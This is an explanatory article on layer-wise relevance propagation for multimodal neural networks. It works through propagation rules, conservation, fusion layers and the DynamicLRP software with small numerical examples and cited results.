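# Layer-wise relevance propagation in multimodal neural networks: how its heatmaps are made and what they can show

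## What relevance means and what LRP sets out to explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. A neural network turns a list of input numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture) into an output score through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, using weights learned in training. LRP works backwards through these steps, dividing up the score layer by layer until every input number has a share. That share, which can be positive or negative, is the input's relevance. A heatmap displays the relevances as colours over the input.

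A multimodal network takes more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and a question about it, or an image of a vibration signal and a few statistics of the vibration. LRP then has to divide one score among quantities as different as pixels and statistics.

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined it as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so several ways of dividing the same score can count as LRP. According to the group's own short account, Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, later work extended the method to recurrent networks and to some models that are not neural networks.

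### Contribution and sensitivity in a linear model

The idea of a share is easiest to pin down in a linear model, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$ called the bias:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

In a linear model, the score is already a sum with one term per input. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use these terms as the explanation, so the relevance of input $i$ is $R_i = w_i x_i$.

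Suppose a linear model has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of zero, and its inputs are 3, 4 and 0. The score is 6 − 4 + 0 = 2, and the relevances are 6, −4 and 0. The first input raised the score, the second lowered it, and the third had no effect.

Sensitivity, by contrast, is the rate at which the score changes when an input changes. In a linear model it is just the weight, so the third input has a sensitivity of 0.5 although it contributed nothing. If the inputs change to 0.5, 0 and 6, the score becomes 4 and the relevances become 1, 0 and 3, but the sensitivities are still 2, −1 and 0.5, as they would be for any inputs.

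Sensitivity is useful for deciding which input to adjust, while contribution explains where this particular score came from. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction and says that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function, not its value. The two quantities can differ greatly. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) describes a synthetic dataset in which the true contribution of every input is known. For one sample, a map of plain gradients (the sensitivities of a nonlinear model) had a correlation of about 0.03 with the true contributions, while LRP and two of the methods described below reached about 0.8 to 0.85. Because the test measured agreement with contributions, it isn't evidence that gradients are bad at measuring sensitivity. It does mean that a reader who mistakes a gradient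 map for a map of contributions can be almost completely misled.

Bach and colleagues treat positive relevance as evidence that whatever the classifier detects is present, and negative relevance as evidence against its presence. This is a separate requirement, because relevances can add up to the score without having the right signs. Their counterexample, applied to the numbers above, divides the score of 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms, 6 and 4. The shares are 1.2 and 0.8, which add up correctly, but the input that lowered the score now appears to support it.

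The bias does not belong to any input. One can spread it evenly over the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in their linear example, or leave it unexplained, in which case the relevances add up to the score only approximately. In a deep network, this choice can determine the result.

### Why one linear approximation of a deep network is not enough

A deep network is not linear, so its score doesn't come as a ready-made sum. The obvious repair is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network by a linear function around some reference input $\tilde{x}$. If the score at the reference is zero, then

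$$f(x) \approx \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})$$

and each term of the sum could serve as a relevance.

The first difficulty is choosing the reference, because an image has thousands of pixels and many points in that space have a score of zero. Bach and colleagues point out that the closest ones can look identical to the original image, so the differences $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ carry no useful information. Searching along a straight line towards an image of another class tends to end at a point that doesn't look like a natural image. For a common type of network without biases, a copy of the input with all its values scaled close to zero is a valid reference, and the terms add up to the score. But Samek and colleagues note that such a point usually lies far from the input and produces spurious negative relevances.

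Gradients are also unreliable in deep networks, where they can vary almost like noise between neighbouring inputs, an effect known as shattered gradients. And some functions have no useful linear part. Near the origin, for example, $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$ depends on the two inputs only jointly.

LRP works backward one layer at a time instead of making a single large approximation. It divides the score among the neurons of the second-to-last layer, then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it, and so on down to the input. Each type of layer has its own formula for this, called a propagation rule, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Each step involves only a weighted sum and a simple function. Samek and colleagues show that many of the rules amount to a small Taylor expansion at each neuron, where a sensible reference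 point is much easier to find.

### The starting value

A classifier computes one score per class, then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. LRP normally starts its backward pass from a class's score before softmax, which Samek and colleagues interpret as the total evidence for that class. The class need not be the one the network predicted. If a network mistakes a rooster for a duck, starting from the rooster score shows which pixels supported the right answer.

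In regression, the network predicts a quantity, and LRP starts from that predicted number. Each input's share of the relevance therefore has the same unit as the prediction, such as hours. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an advantage over classification, where the score has no natural unit.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the aim of a decomposition as explaining why the function reached a certain value rather than zero. Zero is the natural comparison for a classifier with its threshold there, but often not for a regression. Letzgus and colleagues give the example of an auction with two bids, 1,100 and 900, where the selling price is the higher one. Measured from zero, both bidders get roughly half the credit for the price. If the seller had set a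 base price of 1,000, only the first bidder contributed to the gain over that price.

Suppose a network predicts that a machine part has 40 hours of life left. An engineer probably wants to know why the prediction is 40 hours rather than, say, the usual 100. LRP instead divides the full 40 hours among the inputs, and signs of damage may account for only a small part of that total. Subtracting 100 from the output does not help much, since it changes only the bias of the last layer and leaves the relevances of the inputs essentially unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues instead retrain the network around the chosen reference value or rewrite its last two layers.

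A heatmap can hide the starting value. Bach and colleagues divide all relevances in an image by the largest absolute one before colouring them, so a strong score and a weak one may produce equally vivid heatmaps. They warn that this can make weak evidence look prominent.

### Layers, branches and fusion

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or signal, so it can respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state from one step to the next. Its best-known form, the long short-term memory network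 (LSTM), controls that state with gates, numbers between zero and one that multiply the signal.

Multimodal networks usually process each modality, or kind of input, in its own branch and then combine the results, a step called fusion. Fusion may concatenate the branches' outputs (place them side by side), add them, multiply them, or weight them with factors that the network computes from the data (attention). Samek and colleagues, for example, apply LRP to a network that answers questions about pictures. Convolutional layers process the picture, an LSTM processes the question, and the network concatenates their outputs.

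In *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) trained a network to predict how long a rolling-element bearing will last. They turn one vibration channel into an image by plotting 1,000 samples as a line on a pixel grid and shrinking the result to 64 by 500 pixels. From a second channel they compute seven features, including the signal's energy, dominant frequency and kurtosis (a measure of how prone it is to extreme values). The network processes each modality in its own branch of convolutional layers, concatenates the two outputs, passes them through LSTM layers and an attention mechanism, and outputs a single number as its prediction. LRP has to divide that number among the image's 32,000 pixels and the seven features.

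### What other methods measure, and what they cost

The alternative that needs the least computation is gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the sensitivity of the score to it. In a linear model this gives $w_i x_i$ again. In a deep network it is a purely local measure, and it fails where the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Its value is about 0.993, all of it due to $x$, but gradient times input gives 0.034.

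In ReLU networks without biases, LRP with its basic rule in every layer gives the same result as gradient times input, so any advantage over gradient times input in such a network must come from other rules. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a slightly stabilised version of the basic rule is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) adds that LRP and gradient times input both make an implicit comparison with zero.

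Occlusion is a more direct method. It removes one input or replaces it with a neutral value, runs the network again and records the change in the output, called the leave-one-out score. It needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works even on a model available only through a website. But it requires a new run for every input or patch. For the bearing network, going pixel by pixel would require 32,007 extra runs per prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports 2.4 explanations per second for occlusion on a standard image classifier, even with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, against 204.1 for LRP. An LRP explanation took about three times as long as a single forward pass.

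The leave-one-out score tests each input only with all the others present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this weakness. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. The values always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with every input absent. Computing them exactly takes up to $2^d$ runs for $d$ inputs, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 or 20 inputs, beyond which one has to sample. Treating the whole signal image as one input would reduce the bearing network to eight inputs and 256 runs, but it would not show where in the image the relevance lies.

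All of these depend on how "absent" is defined. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, each input has a Shapley value of one half if 0 stands for absence. If 1 stands for absence in the first input and 0 still does in the second, the Shapley values are 0 and 1.

The methods can also disagree when two modalities carry the same information, which is quite likely when both come from the same bearing. In a simplified model, each branch outputs one number and the score is their sum, capped at 1. If both numbers are 1, the score is 1 and stays there when either is removed, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. Gradient times input is also zero for both, because the score is flat at that point. The Shapley values, however, are one half each.

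LRP can give either answer. A network can compute the capped sum with two ReLU neurons, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The second neuron has a bias of −1. If the basic rule assigns relevance to that bias, the bias gets the entire score and both inputs get zero. If the rule leaves the bias out, each input gets one half.

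## How relevance is divided in a layer and where branches are joined or added

### Conservation

If $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in one layer and $R_j$ the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer below it (the one nearer the input), conservation means that

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = f(x)$$

Bach and colleagues obtain this from two conditions on individual neurons. The portions into which LRP splits a neuron's relevance must add up to that relevance, and a neuron's relevance must equal the sum of the portions it receives from all the neurons it feeds. If both conditions hold everywhere, the total relevance cannot change.

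Multimodal networks often don't divide neatly into layers, because branches differ in depth and some connections skip several steps, but this doesn't prevent relevance from being conserved. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that in any network without loops, the relevance of the inputs (counting biases as inputs) adds up exactly to the output score if every neuron passes on all the relevance it receives.

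Conservation leaves a lot of room, as a very small network can show. Suppose an image branch outputs $a = 2$ and a feature branch outputs $b = 1$. The network joins them and computes, without biases,

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.5a + 2b) = 3, \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2 = 5$$

The feature branch lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_2$, so its role in the prediction is mixed. The last layer is easy to divide because the score of 5 is the sum of 2 from $h_1$ and 3 from $h_2$, and those are their relevances. Dividing the relevance of $h_1$ is harder because the two branches have opposite effects on it.

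### Rules for linear and convolutional layers

Write $z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, that is, its activation times the connecting weight. Let $z_k$ be the sum of all contributions to neuron $k$ plus its bias. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

The contributions to $h_1$ are 2 from $a$ and −1 from $b$, which sum to 1. The relevance of $h_1$ is 2, so $a$ gets 4 and $b$ gets −2. The contributions to $h_2$ are 1 from $a$ and 2 from $b$, so $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 2. In total, the image branch gets a relevance of 5 and the feature branch gets 0.

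LRP-0's weakness is that it divides by $z_k$, which can be close to zero. If $b$ were 1.9, $h_1$ would be 0.1 and would add only 0.2 to the output, yet its portions would be 4 for $a$ and −3.8 for $b$. If $b$ rose just above 2, $h_1$ would switch off and both portions would drop abruptly to zero. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0 can jump in this way whenever a ReLU neuron switches on or off. They also added a tiny amount of noise to 40 photographs and ran them through VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. The LRP-0 heatmaps changed by a median of 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for three other rules. The 1.5% change is small, but the score changed by only about 0.000005.

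The epsilon rule adds a small positive number to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon} R_k$$

This form assumes that $z_k$ is positive, as it is for any active ReLU neuron. The added term absorbs some of the relevance, with the largest share lost where the contributions are weak or contradictory. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the fusion layer only, $a$ receives about 3.52 and $b$ about 0.38. The remaining 1.10 is absorbed, and consists of a third of the relevance of $h_1$ and a seventh of that of $h_2$. An epsilon of 0.5 is large, chosen only to make the effect visible. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in the question branch of their network for answering questions about pictures.

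The gamma rule favours positive contributions by strengthening the positive weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l x_l (w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)} R_k, \qquad w^+ = \max(0, w)$$

The sum in the denominator also includes the bias, treated the same way. With $\gamma = 1$, the contribution of $a$ to $h_1$ doubles to 4 while that of $b$ stays at −1, so their portions become 2.67 and −0.67. Both contributions to $h_2$ double, so their portions stay the same. The totals are 3.67 for the image branch and 1.33 for the feature branch.

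The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_l z_{lk}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_l z_{lk}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the contributions, and a bias counts toward the sum that matches its sign. The most common setting, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, ignores negative contributions. In the example, $a$ receives all the relevance of $h_1$ and a third of that of $h_2$, so the totals are 3 and 2.

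Other settings cause a problem when a neuron has no negative contributions, because the second fraction is then undefined. Software usually drops that term, but Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the neuron then passes on $\alpha$ times its relevance instead of all of it. In the small network, the output neuron and $h_2$ both have only positive contributions, so dropping the term with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ would turn a score of 5 into input relevances of 12 and 4. Gibaru and Nyiri propose using plain proportional division at such neurons, which restores the total of 5 and gives input relevances of 5 and 0, the same as LRP-0.

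The same formulas apply to convolutional layers. A pixel that lies in several overlapping windows adds up the portions from all of them.

The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume inputs that are zero or positive. ReLU activations meet this condition, but the network's own inputs may not, since pixel values often include negative numbers after rescaling, and so do standardised features. Samek and colleagues list two rules made for the first layer. For inputs that can take any value, the $w^2$ rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. For pixels, the $z^B$ rule uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$, and replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ by

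$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

The difference matters in dark areas, because a pixel with the value zero always has zero relevance under LRP-0 but can have positive relevance under the $z^B$ rule. This happens when a brighter pixel at that spot would have lowered the neuron's activation. A third option, the flat rule, gives every input of a neuron the same share of relevance, so it shows which region the neuron receives input from but not what the neuron detected there.

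### One total, several answers

| Method | Image $a$ | Features $b$ | Sum | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 | 73% |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ at the fusion layer | 3.52 | 0.38 | 3.90 | 90% |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 3 | not a division of the score |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |

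The three lossless rules in the table all conserve the score of 5, but the image's share ranges from 60% to 100%. Conservation is therefore not evidence that any one of these divisions is right, and a statement such as "the image accounts for 60% of the prediction" is incomplete without the rule used.

The leave-one-out scores don't show which rule is right, because each rule matches only one of them. Setting $b$ to zero raises $h_1$ by 1, which adds 2 to the output, and lowers $h_2$ by 2, which subtracts 2. The output stays at 5, which matches the relevance of zero that LRP-0 gives $b$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output to 2, a change of 3, which matches the relevance that the alpha-beta rule gives $a$. No conserving rule can match both changes, because they add up to 3 and the relevances must add up to 5.

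The zero for $b$ is the sum of −2 and 2. A feature branch with no connection to the output would also get zero, so to tell the two cases apart, one has to look at the separate portions before adding them.

### How deep Taylor decomposition derives the rules

The theory behind the small Taylor expansions at each neuron is called deep Taylor decomposition. Samek and colleagues set it out in two steps.

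The first step approximates a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant:

$$R_k \approx c_k \cdot \max\Big(0, \sum_j x_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

For the output neuron, relevance is exactly the activation times a constant, $c_k = 1$. In lower layers, $c_k$ depends on the activations, but only through sums over many neurons, so it should change slowly. This is plausible but not proven. For $h_1$, which has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, $c_k$ is 2.

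The second step expands this function around a reference point $\tilde{x}$ at which the neuron is still active, or just about to switch off. The function is linear there, so no higher-order terms are left over, and the portion for neuron $j$ is

$$(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$$

Choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference point. At $h_1$, the actual values of $(a, b)$ are $(2, 1)$. LRP-0 compares them with $(0, 0)$, where both branches are zero. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ compares them with $(0.67, 0.67)$, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ compares them with $(1, 1)$. At both of these points the image signal only equals the feature signal, so $h_1$ is zero. The rules disagree because LRP-0 explains $h_1$ relative to no input from either branch, while the alpha-beta rule explains it relative to an image signal just too weak to exceed the feature signal.

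Samek and colleagues prefer reference points close to the actual values, since a distant one is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. LRP-0 does worst by that standard. The theory also covers both first-layer rules. The reference point for $z^B$ must stay within the range of possible pixel values, while the one for $w^2$ is unrestricted. The theory does not cover the flat rule, or the alpha-beta rule with settings other than $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

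### Where relevance leaks away

Biases absorb relevance whenever a rule includes them in its denominator. Suppose the second neuron computed $0.5a + b + 1$ instead of $0.5a + 2b$. Its value would still be 3, but a third of its relevance would go to the bias of 1 and not reach either branch.

In a deep network, the biases can absorb most of the score. Gibaru and Nyiri found that, for VGG-16 on 200 photographs, LRP-0 assigned on average 92% of the score to the biases, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ assigned 16%. Both rules conserved the score up to rounding error when the biases were counted. The LRP-0 heatmaps still contained substantial relevance, but about as much of it was negative as positive, so it largely cancelled in the sum. Conservation in the strict sense can therefore hold even when the pixels together account for very little of the prediction.

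*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes a related method, DeepLIFT, that avoids this leak. It propagates the difference between the actual input and a reference input, so the biases cancel, but the user must choose the reference input.

The epsilon rule leaks relevance by design, and deep Taylor decomposition explains how much. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the reference point for $h_1$ is $(0.67, 0.33)$. The neuron is still active there, and its approximated relevance at that point is 0.67, which is exactly the amount the rule removes from $h_1$. The other 0.43 of the leak comes from $h_2$ in the same way.

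### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image or signal by summarising small windows of activations. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the rules above apply to it. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, and LRP usually gives all the relevance to that value, which is called the winner-take-all rule.

Giving all the relevance to the largest value in a pooling window matches the computation, since the other values had no effect on the result. But it produces many zeros in the heatmap, and if two values in a window are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can move all the relevance from one to the other. Gibaru and Nyiri show that this instability can occur under every rule they study. In their test with noisy photographs, the noise changed which value was largest in 2,785 pooling windows, while 176 ReLU neurons switched on or off. Even so,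 the heatmaps from rules other than LRP-0 barely changed, presumably because near-equal neighbours tend to lead back to almost the same pixels.

A near-tie would matter more in a network that fused two modalities by taking the larger of two branch outputs, because a small change that reversed it would move the relevance from one kind of input to another. Koenen and Wright's software can instead treat max-pooling as average pooling during the backward pass, which spreads the relevance over the window, including values that the network discarded.

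### Concatenation, addition and fan-out

Concatenation needs no rule of its own, because it only places activations side by side. In the linear layer that follows, LRP divides each neuron's relevance among all the joined activations, regardless of which branch they came from. It then splits these relevances by branch and propagates each part back through its own branch. In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the layer after the concatenation, and the split separates the relevance of $a$ from that of $b$.

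The split of relevance between modalities depends on the rules at and above the fusion layer. Below that layer, a rule that conserves relevance can only move it between pixels, but a rule that loses relevance can change the image's total. A deep image branch with many biases may lose more relevance than a shallow feature branch, which makes the image look less important when relevance is summed at the inputs. Summing it where the branches enter the fusion layer avoids this problem.

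Differences in activation scale between branches need not bias the result under LRP-0, gamma or alpha-beta, because these rules depend on activations only through their products with weights. If one branch's activations were ten times larger and its weights in the next layer were ten times smaller, the relevances would stay the same. The flat rule is a poor choice for a fusion layer, however, because a branch with 1,000 outputs would get 1,000 times the relevance of a branch with one.

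Addition works like a linear layer in which all weights are 1. If $c = a + b$, then

$$R_a = \frac{a}{a+b} R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{b}{a+b} R_c$$

When each branch ends in its own score and the network adds the scores, dividing relevance is straightforward as long as both scores are positive, because each branch's relevance is the amount it added. If the scores have opposite signs, their sum can be close to zero, which brings back the small denominators of LRP-0. Dividing relevance in proportion to the scores' absolute values is always stable, but it can credit a branch with supporting a result that it reduced. For example, if scores of 3 and −1 share a relevance of 2, this method assigns them 1.5 and 0.5, while signed division assigns them 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues' counterexample for linear models shows the same fault.

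Many networks also add a layer's input to its output within a branch (a residual connection). Gibaru and Nyiri found that the alpha-beta rule can lose relevance at these additions. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose activations can be negative, the setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ lost a median of 45% of the score. The loss occurred where both summands were negative, which left no positive contribution to assign relevance to. Using the negative contributions in those cases restored conservation.

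In fan-out, the reverse of joining, one activation feeds two or more later layers. LRP adds the relevances that come back from them, following Bach and colleagues' second condition. In the small network, $a$ and $b$ each feed both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the relevance of $a$ under LRP-0 is 4 + 1 = 5.

Samek and colleagues' network for answering questions about pictures contains all three operations. It encodes the question as a list of numbers and concatenates this list with every pair of positions in the processed image. The same small network processes each combination, and the model adds the outputs. In the backward pass, LRP divides relevance among the combinations in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. It then splits each combination's relevance among the two image positions and the question, and adds up the question's relevance over all pairs. Samek and colleagues use the alpha-beta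 rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ from the output down to the picture. Within the LSTM that reads the question, they use the epsilon rule and a special rule for multiplications.

### Choosing a rule

Most users combine several rules. For a typical image classifier, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only near the output, epsilon for the upper layers, gamma or alpha-beta for the lower convolutional layers, and $z^B$ or $w^2$ for the first layer. They restrict LRP-0 because it follows the gradient closely and becomes noisy over many layers. In the lower layers it is hard to separate the positive or negative effect of each pixel, so a rule that favours positive contributions and spreads relevance over groups of pixels works better.

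One suggestion for an unfamiliar ReLU network is to start with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in every hidden layer, which leaves no parameter to set. Its proponents acknowledge that this tends to highlight too much in ordinary image classifiers. The epsilon rule worked well for a convolutional text classifier.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) argue in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the main issue with the modified rules is the need to tune parameters or mix rules for each dataset. The range of settings in use supports them. Koenen and Wright's software sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 by default, so half of the relevance goes to the positive contributions and half to the negative ones. In the small network, with proportional division where all contributions have the same sign, this default reduces the image's share to 40% and gives $b$ positive relevance from $h_1$, even though $b$ lowered $h_1$.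 An engineer who reports only that a heatmap came from "LRP with the alpha-beta rule" omits settings that can reverse the ranking of the modalities.

Nyiri and Gibaru's own solution has no parameters to tune. It multiplies each contribution by the relevance above it and divides by the number of inputs to the neuron, so no denominator can come close to zero. It conserves total relevance only up to a factor. In the small network, it assigns 8.75 to the image and 5 to the features, an image share of 64%. The formula is still one option among many, so the result depends on choosing it.

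Deep Taylor decomposition is a better answer because it gives each rule a meaning and excludes some rules for a given layer. For instance, a reference point with impossible pixel values is hard to defend. But the theory still permits several reference points for the same neuron. In the example, $(0, 0)$, $(0.67, 0.67)$ and $(1, 1)$ are all admissible, and the theory's preference for nearby points is a matter of judgement.

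Another reply is to tune the rule on a measure of quality. A common measure hides patches of the image in order of relevance, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and records how the score falls. The area between the two curves (ABPC) is large if the heatmap ranks the patches well. Gibaru and Nyiri report these values for VGG-16:

| Rule | ABPC | Share of score left to biases | Negative part of heatmap |
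|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 92% | 50% |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.431 | 16% | 0% |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, with the repair | 0.431 | 32% | 20% |
| Random heatmap | −0.001 | | |

On this measure, LRP-0 clearly does worse for this network than the two alpha-beta settings. Those two score too similarly to separate, although only one of them ever shows evidence against the class. LRP-0 did better on a different test, in which Gibaru and Nyiri compared heatmaps for the most likely and the second most likely class. Both alpha-beta settings ranked the pixels almost identically for the two classes (a correlation of 1.00), while LRP-0 distinguished them somewhat better (0.76). Tuning thus narrows the choice of rule, but which rule comes out best depends on the measure.

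Gibaru and Nyiri give the newest answer, using the theory of optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move a quantity from one distribution to another. They treat relevance as a flow through the network in which everything that enters a hidden neuron must leave it. They take a reference from the forward pass, such as the contributions $z_{jk}$, and look for the conserving flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard way to quantify how much two sets of proportions differ, and prove that exactly one flow is closest. This flow is LRP-0 if the reference consists of the signed contributions, and alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ if it consists of only the positive ones.

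This describes the rules in a common form and shows exactly where alpha-beta fails to conserve relevance. It is less successful as an answer to the objection, because one must now choose a reference instead of a rule. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem does not determine a canonical reference or guarantee a faithful result. For the classical rules, the minimum is always zero, so the best flow copies the reference's proportions at every neuron, as the original formulas already did.

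The theory does lead to new rules, including Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the flow with the reference at each connection instead of at each neuron, so that earlier layers also influence the split. Suppose an output of 5 receives 4 from one neuron and 1 from another, and both neurons receive 1 from the same input. Ordinary LRP sends 4 through the first neuron, while the Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33, a compromise between the two layers. On VGG-16, the Sinkhorn rule scored 0.329 on the patch test and took 22 seconds per image, while the simple alpha-beta rule scored 0.431 and took 0.16 seconds. The relevance it assigns also changes when one rescales a hidden neuron and compensates in the next weights, even though the predictions stay the same.

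The choice of rule therefore remains open. Sarpong and Commey count the conservation rule among five mathematical choices that define an attribution, and they ask researchers to report all five along with the heatmap.

### DynamicLRP and arbitrary branching

Applying these rules to a network with many branches used to require a lot of manual coding. Most LRP software assigns rules to modules, such as a convolutional layer or an attention block, so a new architecture may need new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works on single operations instead.

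Deep learning software records every operation of a forward pass in a computation graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP goes through this graph from the output to the inputs and applies a rule to each operation, such as an addition, a matrix multiplication or a concatenation. For each operation, it counts how many later operations still have to return relevance, and it processes the operation only when that count reaches zero. This automatically handles fan-out, where one result feeds several later operations, because all the returned relevances have arrived and can be summed.

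Dividing relevance at an addition requires the values of the summands, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum with respect to each summand is always 1. Values can also be missing at concatenations and averages. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation with a stored value. It uses the stored value to recalculate the missing one, divides the relevance, and carries the result through the operations it had passed.

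Residual connections can cause a deadlock, in which a promise needs a value from an operation that is waiting for that promise. DynamicLRP resolves this by letting the search for values proceed ahead of the relevance propagation. Its running time grows at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass, and its memory use grows with the number of operations that may need promises.

For additions, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms, which improves stability but can give relevance the wrong sign, as described above. Users who accept this default when branches are handled automatically are therefore still choosing a rule.

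Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations and checked them against 15 models for images, text and audio. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs (99.92%), and the 25 missing ones were of only two types. A heatmap needs a rule for each operation, but having those rules is little evidence of the heatmap's quality.

On quality, they compared DynamicLRP with specialised software, using the same kind of patch or pixel test as above (on a different scale, so the numbers are not comparable with Gibaru and Nyiri's):

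| Model | Software | ABPC | Explanations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| Vision transformer | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| Vision transformer | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |

The equal scores on the vision transformer were expected, because Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to imitate the rules of AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, including a gamma of 130 for convolutional layers and 0.001 for linear ones. The result is good evidence that the general software can reproduce a specialised method, although it uses more memory.

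They also tested two language models that answer questions by marking a passage in a text. The word fragment with the highest relevance lay within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. The lower figures in the paper's summary, 93.7% and 95.1%, are for how often the fragment lay within the correct answer. Agreement with the model's answer is the better test of an explanation, but not a very demanding one, because a model that marks a passage can hardly avoid using the words in it.

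One of the 15 models, DePlot, takes both images and text and turns pictures of charts into tables. DynamicLRP had rules for all 2,863 operations in DePlot's graph. Lee and Millan Arias did not test the quality of DePlot's heatmaps or how they divide relevance between image and text.

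## How relevance is divided where signals are multiplied

### Why a product has no obvious division

The rules for linear layers work because a weighted sum has one term per input, but a product has no such terms because each factor's effect depends on the other. For example, if $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$ with $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, the output is 12. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so both leave-one-out scores are 12. Gradient times input also gives 12 for each factor. With either method, the scores add up to 24, twice the output.

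Giving each factor half of the relevance restores the total but treats the two factors equally. One might prefer to credit only one of them if it carries a measurement and the other just scales it. Dividing in proportion to the values, 3 to 4, resembles the rule for addition, but it makes the shares depend on arbitrary units. If the network computed $x$, the factor with value 3, at ten times the scale and divided the next weight by ten to compensate, the share of $x$ would rise from 43% to 88%.

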